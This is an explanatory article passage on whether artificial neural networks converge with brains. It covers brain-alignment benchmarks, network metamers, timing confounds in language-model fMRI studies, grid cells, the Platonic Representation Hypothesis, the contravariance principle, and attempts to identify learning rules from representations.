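A model can score highly on similarity to the brain without processing information as the brain does. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann et al., 2026) compared 47 vision models with brain scans of ten people watching short videos. The best models included one that fills in missing parts of videos, one that matches pictures to captions and one that reconstructs three-dimensional scenes. In many brain regions, several models this different effectively tied. Under linear prediction, the best models predicted a person's brain activity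 at least as well as another person's brain activity did.

They then added a stricter test. In people, activity in V1 predicts activity in V2 well and activity in more distant areas less well, and each region has its own profile of how well it predicts the others. A model of V1 should have the same profile as V1. Every model's profile matched the human profiles less closely than those profiles match each other, and the top-scoring video models did especially badly. One reason is that a layer containing features from many stages of vision can predict V1 without working like V1.

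#### Stimuli that only a network confuses

Most comparisons use natural pictures and sounds, which may not reveal what a network ignores. For example, a unit that adds its two inputs gives the same response to (3, 1) and (0, 4). If only the first pattern occurs in nature, tests with natural inputs would not show that the unit cannot distinguish the two.

Jenelle Feather and colleagues looked for such cases in 2023. They started with noise and adjusted it until a network's activity in a chosen layer matched its activity for a natural image or sound. The network then treated the two as the same, but people often couldn't recognise the artificial one, especially when the match was in a late layer. Other networks often couldn't recognise it either, so each network had learned to ignore more than its task required. Scores on ordinary brain benchmarks did not reveal the problem.

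Training networks to resist adversarial attacks made the artificial stimuli easier for people to recognise but didn't remove the difference. Even so, Feather told Quanta Magazine that today's algorithms resemble parts of a real brain much more than any earlier models did.

#### Sentence position and sentence length

Some of the match between language models and brains has simpler explanations. The signal in brain scans drifts slowly, so two sentences that a person reads close together produce similar recordings whatever they mean. If researchers randomly split the sentences into one set for fitting and another for testing, neighbouring sentences end up in both sets, and a model can score well just by encoding when each sentence appeared.

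In 2024 Ebrahim Feghhi and colleagues reanalysed three datasets that Schrimpf's group had used. With random assignment, a feature containing only this timing information outperformed the language models. They then kept neighbouring sentences together. In the one dataset they examined closely, an untrained language model predicted nothing beyond what sentence length and position explained. Simple features, including the meanings of individual words, also accounted for most of a trained model's score.

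The strongest reply comes from experiments that use a model to control brain activity. In 2024 Greta Tuckute and colleagues used a language model to choose new sentences that should strongly excite or quiet the brain's language areas. The sentences had the predicted effects in people whose data hadn't been used to fit the model. Timing can't explain that result, but the result doesn't show that the model and the brain process sentences by the same steps.

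#### Grid cells

Grid cells are neurons that fire when an animal reaches any of the points that form a triangular grid across its surroundings. In 2018 two groups trained networks to track position during movement, and some units developed similar firing patterns. The networks seemed to have converged on a detailed feature of the brain that nobody had built into them.

Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete challenged this in 2022. *Grid cells and their potential application in AI* (2022) summarises their finding that most of the networks they trained did not develop grid cells, which appeared only with specific settings. One of these settings was encoding position as a bump of activity with a dip around it (a "difference of Gaussians"). Networks could learn the task well without grid cells.

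*Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks* (2020) had reached a different conclusion, after finding grid-like units even in a network with no memory. But those results also depended on the settings, especially the learning rate and a limit on gradient size, and the settings that made grids most common produced square grids.

Ben Sorscher and colleagues replied to Schaeffer that their theory had already explained which settings should produce triangular grids, so failures in other settings were to be expected. If they are right, learning to navigate produces grid cells only under certain constraints on how neurons represent position.

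### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues made the broader claim that as artificial networks grow and improve, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if some learn from pictures and others from text. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's idea that what people perceive is only a shadow of an underlying reality.

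Their evidence came from nearest neighbours. For each of 1,024 captioned pictures, they found the ten others that a vision model represented most similarly, and the ten whose captions a language model represented most similarly. The score is the share of neighbours that appear in both lists:

$$s = \frac{|N_{\text{picture}} \cap N_{\text{text}}|}{k},$$

where $k$ is the number of neighbours, here 10. Better language models had higher scores.

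*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with far more pictures to choose from. A vision model and a language model shared an average of 1.35 of their ten neighbours with 1,024 pictures, but only 0.08 with 15 million. Two vision models or two language models still shared 3.5 to 6.2.

In a small collection, a vision model and a language model may pick the same neighbour for a car because there is only one other car. In a large one, the vision model can find a car in the same pose while the language model finds a caption about the same make. Agreement stayed steady only when the number of neighbours grew with the collection, to 150,000 for the largest. The models therefore agree on broad categories but arrange the details differently.

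Missing information in the captions explains only part of this. Longer captions made the representations of text and pictures more alike, but the gain stopped at 100 to 250 words. Even then, the similarity between a vision model and a language model, measured by RSA, was only 51% to 58% of the similarity between two vision models. Koepke and colleagues also found that, among newer language models, those that scored higher on reasoning tests didn't match vision models any better.

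Other critics question the measures. Large networks can look similar by chance, so Gröger, Wen and Brbić proposed a correction in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026). According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), with this correction overall similarity largely stopped rising as networks grew, but agreement about nearest neighbours kept rising. Koepke and colleagues reply that ten neighbours out of about 1,000 is still a coarse test, so the remaining trend may also reflect broad categories.

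Huh and colleagues had expected some limit, because a picture can contain things that a caption can't express, and vice versa. Their hypothesis could still hold for the part of the world that both describe. But *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to inferring a single underlying reality from similar representations. Models that learn from the same internet data could also be similar because they pick up its accidental patterns.

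### Why hard tasks narrow the choices

Cao and Yamins explain convergence by the contravariance principle, which holds that the harder a task is, the fewer ways there are to do it well. Suppose a series of independent tests is applied to 1,024 candidate networks, and each test eliminates half of those remaining. There are 512 very different networks left after one test, but only one after ten.

The principle also explains why natural images and text should produce more convergence than a simple laboratory task. Almost any representation could let a network tell red from green, but far fewer would let it recognise thousands of objects from any angle.

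Yamins and Nayebi proved a version of this idea for artificial networks. They distinguish weak alignment, in which a linear formula converts one network's activity into the other's, from strong alignment, in which individual units match. Weak alignment usually doesn't reveal whether individual units match, but the units' activation function changes this.

Suppose network A has two units with totals $z_1$ and $z_2$, and network B has two units whose totals are the sum and difference of $z_1$ and $z_2$. A linear formula converts one pair into the other. Both networks then replace negative totals with zero.

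| A's totals | B's totals | A's output | B's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 1) | (0, −2) | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |
| (−1, −1) | (−2, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

B now gives the same output for two inputs that produce different outputs in A, so no formula can recover A's outputs from B's. The networks remain aligned in the next layer only if their units cut off in the same places, which means the units themselves must match.

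The theorem says that if two networks are weakly aligned in two successive layers, the share of matching units in the earlier layer is at least

$$\frac{m}{d},$$

where $d$ is the number of units in the layer and $m$ is the smallest number that the task forces it to use. If a task needs 80 of a layer's 100 units, at least 80% must match. Yamins and Nayebi also prove that, in networks without redundant units, alignment at the last layer almost always implies alignment in the layers before it.

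They conclude that convergence between brains and artificial networks is probably inevitable for minimal solutions to hard tasks. But the proof covers only layered networks with two common activation functions, and the brain has loops, spikes and noise. They acknowledge that nobody knows whether brains have as little redundancy as the theorem requires, and speculate that the need to save energy might reduce it. But brains also average over many cells with overlapping roles, which makes them more redundant. The theorem makes convergence more plausible but doesn't show that it happens in brains.

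#### What the task leaves open

The task limits what a network computes but does little to determine how the network is built. The loss depends only on the network's outputs, so two designs that give the same outputs have the same loss. For example, if a hidden unit replaces negative totals with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, doubling its incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones does not affect the network's outputs. Swapping two hidden units in the same layer, along with their connections, also leaves the outputs unchanged. A layer of 100 units can therefore be arranged in about $10^{158}$ orders that all compute the same function.

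Yamins and Nayebi cite an experiment in which training recurrent networks on harder tasks made their activity more similar across training runs but their weights more different.

Materials, energy supply and available learning rules determine much of a system's design that its task does not. Neurons use spikes because graded signals fade in long axons, and chips use a clock because signals cross them quickly. The loss measures only performance on the task, so it doesn't reflect either choice, just as the distance flown doesn't reflect whether a bird or a jet flew it.

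The division isn't perfect, because resource limits can also shape representations. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field trained a model to describe natural images using as few active units as possible. Its units came to detect edges at particular angles, like many neurons in V1. Networks trained by backpropagation to label photographs develop similar edge detectors in their first layer. Limiting activity and training for accuracy produced similar detectors, probably because edges are so common in natural images.

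### Convergence in evolution

Artificial networks are only a partly independent test of convergence. Convolutional networks copy a simplified version of the cat visual system, and language models learn from text that people wrote. Animals that evolved similar abilities separately provide a more independent test.

The last common ancestor of birds and mammals lived about 320 million years ago. Mammals have a six-layered neocortex, while the corresponding part of a bird's brain consists mostly of clusters of cells. Crows and parrots nevertheless solve some problems about as well as apes do. In 2025 Eneritz Rueda-Alaña and colleagues reported that the sensory circuits of birds and mammals are similar in function, although their excitatory neurons form in different places and at different times in the embryo. Other studies that year found closer relationships between some bird and mammal cell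 types, so it is unclear how much of the similarity evolved separately.

The neurons also differ in how much energy they use. Kaya von Eugen and colleagues found in 2022 that a pigeon's neurons use about a third as much glucose per cell as a typical mammal's.

Comparing bird and mammal brains supports the idea that different layouts can produce similar abilities. It can't show that spikes are the best way to build a brain, because both groups inherited spikes, synapses and slow membranes from their common ancestor.

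Barn owls and gerbils use the same cue to locate sounds, but their brains represent it differently. A sound from the left reaches the left ear a fraction of a millisecond before the right, and many animals use this delay to locate it. In barn owls, each neuron responds best to a particular delay, so the most active cells indicate the direction. In gerbils, each neuron responds to a broad range of delays, and the brain seems to compare the total activity on its two sides. Nicol Harper and David McAlpine calculated in 2004 that the best code depends on head size and the pitch of the sound, so different codes are efficient for the two animals.

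A shared task therefore makes two systems converge only as far as their other constraints agree. A vision network and a monkey see similar edges and objects, which is a good reason to expect their early representations to match. What they need to do with what they see is less similar.

### Whether representations identify the learning rule

A resemblance between the brain and a network trained by backpropagation doesn't show that the brain learns by something like backpropagation. Edge detectors arise from backpropagation with labels, from Olshausen and Field's model without labels, and from whatever process produces them in V1, so finding them doesn't identify the learning rule.

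In *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution*, Leutenegger (2026) trained the same small convolutional network with each of four learning rules and compared each trained version with brain scans of three people viewing 720 pictures. The table gives each rule's accuracy on CIFAR-10 and its RSA score for LOC, an object-selective brain region.

| Rule | Accuracy | RSA score in LOC |
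|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 75.0% | 0.008 |
| Spike timing | 57.4% | 0.004 |
| Predictive coding | 56.7% | 0.004 |
| Feedback alignment | 38.8% | about 0.004 |
| Untrained | 10.0% | −0.003 |

No two trained networks differed significantly in LOC, despite large differences in accuracy. But even comparing one person with the others gave only 0.018, so the data were too noisy to show that the learning rules are equivalent. The networks trained with spike timing and predictive coding also used backpropagation in their final layers.

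Comparisons between artificial networks and the brain can be fragile. In *Supervised Training Rapidly Degrades Early Visual Cortex Alignment* (2026), Leutenegger first reported that predictive coding and spike timing preserved much more similarity to the primary visual cortex (V1) than backpropagation did. He later traced the result to a software error, and after he fixed it, predictive coding lost more similarity than backpropagation.

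Even his finding that untrained networks match V1 better than trained ones depends on the analysis. The untrained network scored 0.030 higher than the one trained by backpropagation with the original method, but 0.011 lower after he put all units on the same scale. A similar choice changed the result in the dog, cat and car example. *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1* (2026) tried 36 combinations of such choices and found that they determine which network matches V1 better. A single number for each picture's brightness matched V1 as well as the untrained network did.

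*Nonlinear Direct Feedback Alignment for Scalable Backpropagation-Free Training* (2026) compares backpropagation through time with a form of feedback alignment that sends the output error straight to the hidden units. It examines how closely networks trained with each rule match recordings from the prefrontal cortex during a decision task. Both networks became more like the recordings as their performance improved. The feedback-alignment network ended up closer, but the averages come from only three runs. The contravariance principle predicts the shared trend, since the task pulled both networks in the same direction.

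The learning rule can still affect a representation when several representations would solve the task equally well. For example, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it can multiply one hidden activity by ten and divide it by ten in the next layer. This changes the distances between hidden patterns without changing the reconstruction. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) proves that in a simple network of this kind, the training procedure determines whether separate runs produce matching distances. A difference in distances might therefore help identify the learning rule, but only if researchers can rule out differences in starting weights, data and measurement.

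Changes during learning reveal more about a network's learning rule than the finished representation does. *Identifying Learning Rules From Neural Network Observables* (2020), in which Yamins and his colleagues analyzed 1,056 networks, found that simple classifiers could identify the type of rule even in network designs they had not been trained on. The results suggest that repeated recordings from several hundred neurons might be enough to identify the type of rule.

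*Distinguishing Learning Rules with Brain Machine Interfaces* (2022) proposes a more specific test. Suppose a cursor moves according to the sum of two neurons' activity, but the brain's internal estimate of this relationship credits only the first neuron. A rule that sends errors back through this estimate would change only the first neuron's activity, while learning by trial and reward would, on average, change both. In simulations, the direction of the change in activity showed which kind of learning had taken place, provided the estimate was wrong enough for the two predictions to differ.
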